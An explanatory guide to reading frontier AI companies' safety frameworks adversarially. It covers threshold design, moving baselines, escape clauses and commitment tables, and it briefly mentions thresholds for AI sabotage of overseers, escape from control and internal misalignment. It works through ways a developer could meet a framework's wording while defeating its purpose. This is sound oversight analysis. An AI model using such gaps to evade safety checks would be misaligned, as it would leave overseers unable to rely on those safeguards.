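# Adversarially reading frontier AI safety frameworks for loopholes and escape clauses

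## What frontier safety frameworks are and what counts as a loophole

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI company sets out which dangerous abilities it will look for in its most capable models, and what it will do if it finds them. The frameworks cover severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Companies write these documents themselves and can revise them, although laws in California and the European Union now refer to them.

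Reading a framework adversarially means looking for ways a company could follow the wording while doing what the framework was meant to prevent, much as a tax adviser reads a tax code. The reader need not believe that the company will ever do this. Lawyers review contracts the same way before their clients sign, even though they mostly trust the other party.

### The if-then structure

Most frameworks consist of conditional promises. The Carnegie Endowment's primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or further development if it needs time to add them.

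In the primer's weapons example, a model could coach someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, until that person had a substantial chance (above 10 percent, say) of making and releasing a catastrophic biological weapon. The developer could then offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting that help. It would also have to guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so well that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who holds the weights can train the model's refusals away. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model, or even store it.

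If-then commitments appeal partly because people who expect models to become dangerous soon and people who expect they never will can accept the same promise. The doubters expect it to require some testing and little else. But nobody can run the decisive experiment, since it would mean asking volunteers to build and release a weapon. Developers instead use easier tests, often questions about biology and chemistry, and argue from the scores. Deciding whether the "if" condition has been met therefore requires judgement.

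### Where frameworks came from

The idea for frontier safety frameworks came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with originating the approach. METR's own proposal, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), went online a week later. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic said that perhaps its most notable promise was to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

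OpenAI published a "Beta" framework before the end of that year, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. They promised, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published frameworks by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Of the other eight signatories, six, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published no framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had issued a framework for on-device AI.

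### The parts of a commitment

METR's 2023 proposal listed five components of a good policy: limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. That list is useful for writing a framework, but for finding loopholes it is better to divide a commitment by the five places where it can fail without anyone breaking it. The reader can ask a question about each.

1. What is the threshold? OpenAI's 2025 framework sets its "High" level for biology at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice making a known threat, measured against the tools available in 2021. The result depends on how much help is meaningful, who is a novice, and why the comparison is with 2021.
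2. Who decides that a model has crossed it? Usually the company does, and it decides twice. The industry body for large developers explains in the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* that frameworks typically use two thresholds in sequence. The developer first asks whether the model has the dangerous ability, and then whether the safeguards make it acceptable to go ahead anyway.
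3. What must the company then do? In its first framework Google DeepMind wrote that, if safeguards were not ready in time, it would "put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise early-warning tests. An opponent stops at the second "or". More testing could satisfy that sentence with no pause at all, provided it kept models from reaching the dangerous level unprotected.
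4. What are the exceptions? Some come from the designers of the whole approach. METR suggested in 2023 that a developer might continue scaling if it judged the risks from other developers unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing them. The developer would have to admit openly that its own scaling was no longer safe.
5. Who may amend the commitment, and how? METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, including a full rewrite in February 2026. The company had always had that power, as a commentary published on the day of the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out.

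A sixth question is what happens outside the document when a company breaks its promise. Even a perfectly drafted promise does little good if breaking it has no consequences.

### Loopholes, escape clauses and vague words

People use "loophole" loosely for any wording they dislike. It helps to separate four things, and an invented clause is enough to show all of them:

> If we determine that a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, we will put strong safeguards in place before we release that model to the public, unless a competitor has already released a comparable model without them.

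"Substantially" and "strong" are vague, so two honest people could look at the same test results and disagree about whether the clause applies. Parchomovsky and Stein (2016) illustrate the difference between rules and standards with traffic law: a ban on driving above 55 miles per hour is a rule, and a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard. A standard leaves room for abuse, but vagueness alone does not make it a loophole, because a cautious company can read it strictly.

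The words after "unless" form an escape clause, a provision that openly lets the company relax its commitment under a stated condition. The Carnegie Endowment primer recommends such clauses, under that name, so that cautious developers do not fall behind reckless ones. A reader can still object that the condition is too easy to meet, for instance because the clause gives no test for "comparable".

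The loophole is in the phrase "release that model to the public". A company that sells access to five thousand businesses under contract, or uses the model across its own offices, has not released it to the public. The company complies with the clause as written, but a malicious customer or employee can still get the help the clause was meant to deny them. METR's 2023 sketch of a similar commitment closed the internal-use half of this gap by specifying that a developer without adequate safeguards should refrain from deploying the model, "including internally".

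Creative compliance means arranging one's affairs to meet the letter of the law while defeating the policy behind it. It is conduct by a company, whereas a loophole is a feature of a text. The term comes from the study of tax and company law. *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (McBarnet, 2001), which draws partly on work with Christopher Whelan, uses it in this sense. The paper's best example is the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. British law required a parent company to include a subsidiary's debts in its accounts if it owned more than half the subsidiary's equity or controlled who sat on its board. So a parent would take half the shares and give its bank the other half. Each appointed half the directors, but the parent's directors had two votes each and the bank's had one. The parent could then control every decision without the company legally counting as its subsidiary.

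The same trick works on the invented clause because it applies to "a model". A company could ship two models, each able to give only part of the dangerous help, with software that passes a user's questions between them. The product would cross the threshold even though neither model would on its own.

McBarnet finds that creative compliance exploits gaps, exceptions and precise rules. When British employers avoided national insurance, a payroll tax, by paying bonuses in shares, legislators extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange. Employers could see from the precise definition exactly what to avoid, so they switched to fine wine. Replacing a vague word such as "substantial" with a numerical threshold makes a safety framework easier to check, but it also makes it easier for a developer to stay just below the threshold.

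The account so far treats a loophole as a mismatch between a rule's words and its purpose. The legal scholar Leo Katz rejects this "mismatch theory", as he calls it, in *Why What Everybody Thinks About Loopholes Must Be Wrong* (The Volokh Conspiracy). In *A Theory of Loopholes* (2010), he argues that most loopholes have nothing to do with rules that cover too much or too little. He compares them to the manipulation of voting agendas, which no halfway decent voting rule can exclude. *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind it* (Sandroni and Katz, 2023) offers formal proofs that people can circumvent every reasonable legal system openly, without lying or breaking any rule, and that anti-evasion rules can have only limited success.

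The ordinary definition is good enough for reading safety frameworks, since most of the clauses in question fit their purposes badly. But if Katz is right that every reasonable body of rules has loopholes, finding one is no evidence that the drafters put it there on purpose. A redraft should then aim to close the easy and dangerous loopholes, because closing all of them is probably impossible.

### Finding the purpose

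A gap in a rule is a loophole only if it defeats the rule's purpose. If the invented clause's only purpose were to keep anonymous members of the public away from the model, selling the model to vetted businesses would not exploit a loophole, because the rule would be working as intended.

The safest evidence of a framework's purpose is what the company itself has written. Courts do something similar, and *Reading Law*, Scalia and Garner's manual on interpreting legal texts, accepts a preamble or purpose clause as a permissible indicator of meaning. In a framework, the equivalents are the opening pages, the definitions of harm, and the sentences that explain what the safeguards are for. OpenAI describes its 2025 framework as its approach to capabilities that "create new risks of severe harm", by which it means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage running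 to hundreds of billions of dollars. Anthropic wrote in its 2025 policy that its required safeguards "are intended to mitigate risk to acceptable levels". For companies that signed the Seoul commitments, those commitments are also evidence of purpose.

Loopholes should be judged against a framework's stated purpose, not one the reader supplies. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares OpenAI's framework with a catalogue of 24 categories of AI risk and finds that OpenAI does not prioritize 21 of them for evaluation. This is a useful description of scope, but it does not reveal 21 loopholes, because OpenAI never offered the framework as its answer to unfair discrimination or environmental harm. Criticism of the framework's narrow aim may be deserved, but it is separate from the claim that the framework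 has loopholes.

A company's stated aims can also be too vague to show whether a clause is a loophole. METR noted in the March 2025 edition of its comparison that there is no consensus on what an "acceptable level" of risk is. A clause can also serve one aim while defeating another. The competitor exception in the invented clause makes sense if the company wants to limit the risk its own model adds, since the rival's model is already out there. But it undermines the aim of keeping total risk low, because it lets every developer lower its standards to match the least careful one. The practical course is to state which purpose a finding assumes, and to prefer the least demanding one the company has professed, because a clause that fails even that has a serious defect.

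### What the method can and cannot show

An adversarial reading establishes what a text permits. Coggins and colleagues grade each provision by whether it allows, encourages, requests or demands an action, and for whom. Applying this method to OpenAI's framework, they show that the chief executive can act without the company's internal safety group, because OpenAI wrote explicitly that the group cannot "filibuster". The text alone supports that result. Their broader claim, that the framework demands no risk evaluation at all, is weaker. It rests partly on the remark that the framework is materially only a PDF file, and by that standard no written policy could demand anything.

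The fact that a framework permits something does not show that the company intends to do it, because a company unsure of the science could write the same loose wording as one planning to cheat. Microsoft says it uses qualitative thresholds because it needs flexibility while the understanding of these risks is still young, and Anthropic warned with its first policy that "rapid iteration and course correction will almost certainly be necessary". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria and gave the best of them 34 percent, but they accept that discretionary language may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty.

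Stelling and colleagues point out that a company may do more than its framework promises and score badly because the framework leaves this out. A company may also do less than it promises. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, a published report on a model's testing, although its framework included a commitment to share evaluation results. Even a hostile reading of the framework would not have predicted this, because xAI broke its commitment outright instead of using a loophole. Telling these cases apart takes outside inspection. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there has been little of that so far, partly because most frameworks are recent, companies publish little, and no standard external audit exists.

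## Collecting the documents and listing what is promised

Before testing a framework for loopholes, a reader has to find out what the company has promised, which can be hard even for insiders. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a former OpenAI employee recalls that details of safety procedures stayed inside separate teams: "I could never really tell what we had promised". The reader first collects every document in which the company describes its safety commitments, then lists the promises in a table, one per row.

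### The document set

METR keeps an index of published frameworks, which is a good place to start. The full set for one company contains:

- the current framework and every earlier version, with dates
- redlines, which are copies that mark each change from the version before
- system cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models
- periodic risk assessments, such as the Risk Report that Anthropic publishes every three to six months
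- roadmaps and other lists of goals
- documents that the company wrote for regulators
- announcements and summary pages

Old versions matter because a deleted promise leaves no trace in the current text. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy on its first page as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The introduction to *Version 3.4* (2026) describes it as "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that OpenAI's 2025 revision dropped an earlier requirement to test fine-tuned models, which are models given further training for a particular use. Fortune (2025) reported his criticism along with his praise for the update as a whole.

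Redlines save time, but companies do not always supply them where they would help most. Anthropic offers one for version 2.2 and for each version from 3.1 to 3.4, but not for version 3.0, the complete rewrite of February 2026. A redline of that rewrite would probably be unreadable, since nearly every line would be marked. A reader can instead make a commitment table for each version and compare the tables.

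Summary pages belong in the set because a company may describe its commitments more firmly there than in the policy itself. On its page about voluntary commitments, Anthropic writes "we will implement additional safeguards" for any model that crosses a capability threshold. One threshold in version 3.4 of its policy concerns AI systems that might sabotage the people relying on them. For that threshold, Anthropic plans to describe the models' behaviour, its monitoring and the level of risk in its Risk Reports. It expects, but does not guarantee, that it will meet the stricter criteria it recommends to the whole industry. Where the two texts differ, the table should follow the policy and record the difference.

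### Documents written for regulators

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to have one too. A company can submit its existing framework, but OpenAI and Anthropic have each written another.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in response to both sets of rules. It keeps this document alongside its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently. In the Preparedness Framework, severe harm means casualties in the thousands or damage on a similar scale, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework includes a model's material contribution to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The Frontier Governance Framework also covers harmful manipulation,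 such as election interference, which is not one of the Preparedness Framework's three tracked categories. Someone who read only the Preparedness Framework could wrongly report that OpenAI has no written approach to election interference. The approach is limited, however, as OpenAI calls it "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it.

Anthropic announced a similar split in December 2025. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. In a footnote to version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats as an example, and addresses statutory definitions in "separate compliance frameworks".

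In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher objects to this arrangement on behalf of the Midas Project, a group that tracks changes to company safety policies. Gallagher argues that Anthropic's detailed promises were not legally binding and that its binding document was vague. Stelling and colleagues scored the 2025 version of the voluntary policy because they, too, considered it the more comprehensive of the two documents. An innocent explanation is that a company may be penalized for missing an ambitious goal in a legal document, so its lawyers will want the goal kept elsewhere. Whatever the reason, each row of the commitment table needs a note of which document it comes from, because a promise in one may have no counterpart in the other.

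### One row per promise

The table has six columns: actor, verb, condition, action, deadline, and evidence an outsider could check. OpenAI's promise about changes to its *Frontier Governance Framework* fills all six. If it makes a material update (condition), OpenAI (actor) will (verb) publish a changelog with its justifications (action) within 30 days (deadline). An outsider who keeps dated copies of the framework can compare them with the changelog (evidence). OpenAI decides which updates are material, but an outsider could also use the saved copies to find a change that OpenAI chose not to log.

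Most promises leave at least one cell empty, and the empty cells are where to look for loopholes. In the same document, OpenAI writes that if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, "the model is not deployed" without further mitigation. The sentence names no actor, so the reader has to look elsewhere to find out who decides what is acceptable. An empty deadline cell is just as useful. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had completed a round of evaluations three days late, which it could do only because its policy then set an interval of three months. If the policy had called for "regular" evaluations, nobody could have said that they were late.

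A long sentence often holds several promises, and the reader should split it at each "and". Alternatives joined by "or" stay in one row, because the company can choose the easier one. In version 3.4, for example, Anthropic promises to keep its practice in line with the safeguard descriptions in its Risk Reports "or track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It could therefore drop a safeguard and comply by reporting this later, generally in the next Risk Report. Anthropic also promises effort, saying it "should make a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk.

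The evidence column takes the most work, because the reader must ask who holds the evidence. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) places clauses from company frameworks next to the requirements of the EU code. One entry concerns Anthropic's list of specific chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic shared the list only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute. It may have had good security reasons for this, but the public could not check whether a model had reached any of the listed capabilities.

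### Grading the verbs

The verb determines what would count as breaking the promise. Version 3.4 supplies an example of each main grade.

| Verb | Anthropic's wording | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| will | "We will publish a Risk Report every 3-6 months" | Seven months without a report |
| expect | "We expect to continuously meet" the industry criteria for known chemical and biological weapons | Only proof that Anthropic did not believe this when it wrote it |
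| aim | "We will aim to minimize redactions" in public Risk Reports | Only proof that Anthropic did not try |
| may | "we may provide public notice" of a substantiated breach with a material safety risk | Nothing |

The third example contains the word "will", but Anthropic promises only to aim. "Will strive to" and "will work toward a practice of" belong in the same grade. A reader who only searched for "will" would overcount the firm promises.

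OpenAI wrote much of its *Frontier Governance Framework* in the present tense, as in "OpenAI implements appropriate safety mitigations". Such sentences describe what the company does now. Whether they also bind the company next year depends on the law that refers to the document, so they need their own grade. The word "appropriate" raises a separate problem, as do vague thresholds, because a firm verb commits the company to little when the company can decide what the verb applies to.

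A soft verb is sometimes the honest choice. Anthropic says it "cannot make guarantees" about misuse because attackers keep adapting, and no developer could truthfully promise that its filters will stop every attack. The grade measures how far an outsider can rely on a sentence, regardless of why it was worded that way.

### Plans, recommendations and goals in Anthropic's policy

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December. Its commitments are hard to identify because Anthropic mixes together its own plans, advice to the whole industry, and goals.

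For each capability threshold, a long table lists Anthropic's plans in the middle column and what it recommends for every frontier developer in the right-hand column. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argues that if one careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The two columns can differ widely. One threshold covers models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. The industry recommendation would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels on the research organisation RAND's scale, strong enough that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to cause catastrophic harm with stolen model weights. Anthropic's own plan is to extend protections at least as strong as its present ones to more kinds of use,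 study the most worrying routes to such weapons, and share recommendations with policymakers. A reader who mistook the right-hand column for a promise would wrongly think Anthropic had committed to the recommended level of security.

The reader also has to trace each entry in the middle column to its source, because Anthropic's footnote describes the column as an overview of commitments from other parts of the policy and related documents, with no additional plans. For example, Anthropic writes in this column that it will "resource and complete" ambitious research projects on security. These projects come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a published list of safety goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments but rather public goals". An adversarial reader should therefore record this "will" as an "aim", because the company could rely on the weaker meaning, even though critics could point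 out that the footnote uses the word "commitments".

Anthropic firmly commits to maintaining the roadmap, publishing a redacted version and saying whether it has met the goals. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of the goals by launching the security projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. An appendix to the policy adds promises that depend on what competitors do, and these promises have separate rows in the list.

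### One passage, counted

Section 3.1 of the policy, which covers the scope and timing of Risk Reports, is short enough to set out in full. It is also a favourable example, because schedules are easier to state precisely than safety standards. Anthropic is the actor in every row.

| Row | Verb | Condition | Action | Deadline | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | will | None | Publish a Risk Report | Every 3–6 months | Publication dates |
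| 2 | will | None | Assess risks as of a stated coverage date | At most 30 days before publication | Both dates |
| 3 | will | A model is in public use on the coverage date | Cover it | Each report | List of released models |
| 4 | will | Anthropic has determined that an internal model could pose risks significantly above those in an earlier report | Cover it | Each report | None |
| 5 | will | Anthropic uses an internal model for large-scale, fully autonomous research | Cover it | Each report | None |
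| 6 | will | Anthropic releases a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has publicly analysed | Publish an analysis of its risks | On release | Partial: test scores |
| 7 | will | Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose risks significantly above those it has publicly analysed | Publish an analysis of its risks | Within 30 days of the determination | None |
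| 8 | may | None | Include other models | None | Not needed |

The risks in rows 4 and 7 are those of high-stakes misalignment and of automated research.

Row 8 is a permission, which leaves seven promises. All seven use "will", but only rows 1 to 3 are both firm and checkable from outside. Rows 4, 6 and 7 take effect only when Anthropic reaches a conclusion of its own, and the 30 days in row 7 start only then. Row 5 depends on a fact about the company's internal work that outsiders cannot see. Row 3 is the weakest of the first three because Anthropic does not define public deployment in the passage, and a model sold only to selected customers might not count.

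The checkable rows can be tested against the Risk Report that Anthropic published on 14 August 2026. Its coverage date was 15 July, exactly the permitted 30 days before publication. The duty to publish Risk Reports had begun on 24 February, so the report also met the six-month limit. Anthropic had added the coverage-date rule only five weeks before the report, to avoid rushed analysis of very recent changes.

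Outsiders cannot always check a strongly worded promise. Anthropic opens the policy's governance section with "We commit to the following governance measures". It promises to show unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, update its board every quarter on reported breaches, and commission an outside review of procedural compliance about once a year. These promises are fairly exact, but Anthropic does not promise there to publish proof that it has kept any of them. They still have some value because an employee can cite them in a complaint. The public can check that Anthropic posts each new version of the policy by the day it takes effect and logs the changes. Former employees have their contracts, so they can check Anthropic's promise not to use contracts to stop them raising safety concerns in public.

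### Two systematic readings

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from established practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. One researcher scored each criterion first, and two others reviewed all 780 scores. A company got 0 percent on a criterion if it did not mention it, 25 percent if it addressed it partially, 50 percent if moderately, and 100 percent if it met the highest standard.

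The median company scored 18 percent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, with 8. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its framework and does not apply to the 2026 rewrite. The researchers also calculated that a framework combining the best score any company earned on each criterion would get 54 percent, so a typical company could triple its score by adopting promises its peers already make. Meta scored highest on risk tolerance, which means stating how much risk a company will accept in terms of probability and severity, with only 22 percent.

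Companies lost points for discretionary language, so "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". This is partly why Meta, with 21 percent overall, finished just ahead of Google DeepMind, with 20. Google DeepMind had written, for example, that its safety arguments "may be updated if deemed necessary", where its previous version had "will be updated". But a promise and a permission sometimes received the same score. OpenAI and xAI both got 50 percent on pausing development when safeguards fall short, although OpenAI committed to halting at its critical thresholds and xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". A table that keeps each company's original verb would show this difference.

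A low score may only reflect what a company left out of its framework, and scores are low partly because the benchmark is one that older industries took decades to reach. A high score does not show that a promise is a good one. For instance, Stelling and colleagues checked whether a company defines thresholds, but not whether it set them too high to catch a dangerous model. They also note that companies outside the leading five earned the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because they face less pressure to carry out what they write. The researchers disclose that G42, which came third, had help with its framework from SaferAI, the organisation that ran the study.

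Coggins and colleagues concluded that OpenAI's 2025 framework does not guarantee any risk mitigation practice. They drew on affordance theory, the study of what an object makes possible, and graded the framework on a scale from *allows* to *demands* for three actors: the chief executive or a delegate, the internal Safety Advisory Group, and the board's Safety and Security Committee. Where the framework leaves an actor discretion, the grade for that actor is weak. For example, OpenAI wrote that its leadership "can approve or reject" the advisory group's recommendations, so the framework *allows* the chief executive to reject them. OpenAI also wrote that the board may reverse a decision, which Coggins and colleagues graded as a *request* for intervention rather than a *demand*.

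Asking who holds each power is the strongest part of the method, and the actor column of a commitment table records the same information. The grading is less consistent. Coggins and colleagues say that the framework *allows* evaluation of a risk category that OpenAI does not mention, but that it *encourages* the release of medium-capability models where OpenAI deletes the "medium" capability level. The framework is silent in both cases, so "allows" would fit both. They also argue that the board committee lacks independence because the chief executive co-leads it, but their evidence is OpenAI's 2024 announcement that it had formed the committee. The current membership is worth checking before repeating the point.

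OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for reducing risks sufficiently. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found the new version clearly better than the old one, but still not "much of a commitment", because OpenAI generally did not say how certain it must be that its safeguards work. This criticism is narrower than the claim that the framework "guarantees nothing", and easier to support from the text.

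Neither criticism shows that OpenAI skipped any safety work. Coggins and colleagues themselves list tests that OpenAI ran on its o3 and o4-mini models for hallucinations, bias and other problems outside the framework's priorities.

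## Testing the capability thresholds

In a commitment table, the threshold goes in the condition column, and the promised safeguards don't apply until a model meets it. Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI all revised their thresholds in 2026, so a reader can see which defects each company fixed, left or added. As of summer 2026, the latest versions were dated 7 April (Meta), 17 April (Google DeepMind) and 30 June (xAI).

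### The substitution test

The quickest way to test a threshold is to describe a model that plainly has the feared ability and check whether the company could truthfully say the model falls below the threshold. The description should take the feared outcome from the company's own text and specify who uses the model, for what, and how often it succeeds. The reader then goes through the threshold phrase by phrase, looking for one that the company could truthfully say the model doesn't meet. Changing one fact at a time, such as the model's running cost or whether a rival model exists, shows which phrase creates the loophole.

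Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains two thresholds, or "critical capability levels", for AI that speeds up AI research. The higher one covers a model that can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" in this field, at roughly the same total cost. A model that can do the same work at three times the cost is below this threshold, and so below the level at which Google DeepMind recommends its strictest security, even though a company racing to build better AI might gladly pay that much. The lower threshold covers a model that "has been used to accelerate AI development" and has substantially sped up progress as a result. A model that could double the pace of research, but that nobody has yet used for this, is below the lower threshold.

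Google DeepMind partly addresses this problem with "alert thresholds", which should give warning before a model reaches a critical level. Both invented models would probably set one off. But the company can then move the alert threshold if it judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level.

### Words of degree

Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model is high-risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute to" one of the listed threat scenarios. Meta defines this as being "a material factor in a given outcome", but "material" is also a matter of degree. One of the scenarios is a cyberattack carried out for "significantly less cost and/or time" than would be possible without frontier AI. If a model cuts the cost of a ransomware attack from $100,000 to $60,000, two honest assessors could disagree about whether the saving is significant.

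Companies can write thresholds that are easier to test. Meta and Google DeepMind both refer to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", and Meta adds a test in a footnote. Meta would look for models that max out benchmarks in several fields within six months of each benchmark's release, and that do so for at least two recent benchmarks per field within 18 months. An opponent could still argue about which fields count, but much of the argument would be about dates anyone can look up.

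Google DeepMind instead added a lower tier in April, called tracked capability levels. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the new tier covers attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Misjudging what counts as severe now matters less, because a model just short of that level still gets some safeguards. The definition of "severe" is still important because only the upper tier requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the change an improvement but noted that the framework still relies on internal judgment.

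### Baselines that move

A threshold based on added help or risk needs a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses it. Suppose a company counts a model's help as meaningful only if it raises the share of novices who complete a dangerous laboratory task by at least 10 percentage points. Without AI, 5 percent succeed. The company releases five models, each slightly better than the last.

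| Release | Novices who succeed | Gain over the previous row | Gain over no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | | |
| First | 12% | 7 points | 7 points |
| Second | 19% | 7 points | 14 points |
| Third | 26% | 7 points | 21 points |
| Fourth | 33% | 7 points | 28 points |
| Fifth | 40% | 7 points | 35 points |

None of the five models crosses the threshold if the company compares each one with what was available the day before its release, but the second model does if the comparison is with no AI. By the fifth release, eight times as many novices succeed as at the start, yet the company could truthfully have reported no meaningful increase each time.

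Meta defines an uplift study as an experiment that measures how much a model helps people compared with a control group that has "existing resources, such as textbooks, the internet, and existing AI models". This baseline can rise as new models are released. Meta's framework is inconsistent, because elsewhere it uses a fixed baseline, as in the cyber scenario that compares costs with a world without frontier AI. Google DeepMind states in a footnote that its misuse levels measure extra harm against "a baseline without generative AI".

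xAI has used a moving comparison in practice. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that the model solved 53 percent of the hacking challenges in a benchmark called Cybench, up from 43 percent for Grok 4. xAI concluded that the model did not substantially increase cybersecurity risk because it "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities". In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) put the top Cybench score at about 93 percent. A later Grok could therefore solve three-quarters more challenges than Grok 4.20, and xAI could repeat the same sentence.

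A moving baseline can be defended on the same grounds as a competitor exception, that each release adds little to what is already public. It also has the same weakness, because these small additions can still add up to too much. The company also controls part of the baseline, since it could withdraw or restrict its own older models unless it has published their weights.

Google DeepMind avoids the problem for updates to its own models by comparing each new version with the last one that went through a full assessment. Small gains therefore add up until they call for another full assessment.

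### Conditions joined by "and"

Every "and" in a threshold gives the company another condition it can deny. Google DeepMind requires a new full assessment of an updated model only if the update brings "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and the company believes the increase could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks. Suppose an update doubles a model's hacking skill, and the company had accepted the previous version because its filters blocked dangerous requests. If the company believes the filters still work, it doesn't have to do a new full assessment, even though it last examined them on a much weaker model.

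In Meta's example of what would make a model high-risk for cyberattacks, the model must take over a realistic corporate network from start to finish at least once in ten tries, "without triggering any alerts/detections from standard defenses". A model that took over the network all ten times but set off one alert each time would not qualify. Meta presumably reasons that defenders can stop an attack they notice, but attackers sometimes finish before anyone responds. A better condition would be that defenders could not have stopped the attack in time. Because this is only an example, Meta could still rate such a model high-risk on other evidence.

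### Being the only cause

Under Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, a model could reach the top threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two companies each release a model that can guide a small group through making a biological weapon, neither model uniquely enables that scenario. On a literal reading, the first model would therefore no longer meet the threshold once the second was released.

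The change log of the 2026 version shows what Meta did about this.

| | First framework (2025) | Version 2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard for high and critical risk | "uniquely enable" | "substantially contribute to" |
| Measure at critical risk | "Stop" | "Develop with Mitigations" |
| Measure at high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" |

Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls the new version "more rigorous". That is right about the threshold, which more models will now cross, but harder to defend for the consequences of crossing it. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* promised to stop development, though only if Meta could not mitigate the risk. Meta now says it will proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but does not define "acceptable" numerically.

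One branch of the critical threshold still uses the old standard. That branch applies if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. The old standard matters less than it once did, because a model that doesn't meet it can still be critical if continued development could substantially contribute to a scenario, and will usually be high-risk if not.

The more serious problem is in the measurement. If an equally good rival is already on the market, the weapon-making model in the earlier example still clearly contributes under the new wording. But an uplift study whose control group has the rival's model will measure uplift close to zero, because both groups will do about equally well. An opponent could use such a study to bring back the sole-cause standard without changing the threshold's wording. Meta also uses other evidence, including comparisons with human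 experts, so it does not have to rely on such a study.

### Missing risk areas

If a framework sets no threshold for an area of risk, a model can be extremely dangerous in that area without crossing one. Meta discusses radiological and nuclear weapons but sets no threshold for them, arguing that "materials access is a strong bottleneck to nuclear risk". This may well be true today, but the bottleneck would not help if a model found a way around it, for example by showing smugglers how to defeat export controls. Google DeepMind, by contrast, includes nuclear threats in the same critical level as biological ones.

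Whether Meta's omission is a loophole depends on the framework's stated purpose. Meta says the framework is for capabilities that could lead to "severe, large-scale outcomes", which include a nuclear explosion. But it includes only risks that meet four criteria, one of which is that the harm is immediate or beyond remedy. Meta has disclosed the resulting gap, acknowledging that some catastrophic harms fail these criteria, for instance because they develop gradually, and saying that other internal processes deal with them.

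Deleted risk areas are harder to notice. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed cyberattacks as a possible serious risk but said the threshold was "not clear at present". Version 3.0 dropped the category without settling the question, as Anterola and colleagues point out. A simple way to catch such omissions is to list every risk area that any company covers, or used to cover, and mark the ones each framework leaves out.

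### Limits with numbers

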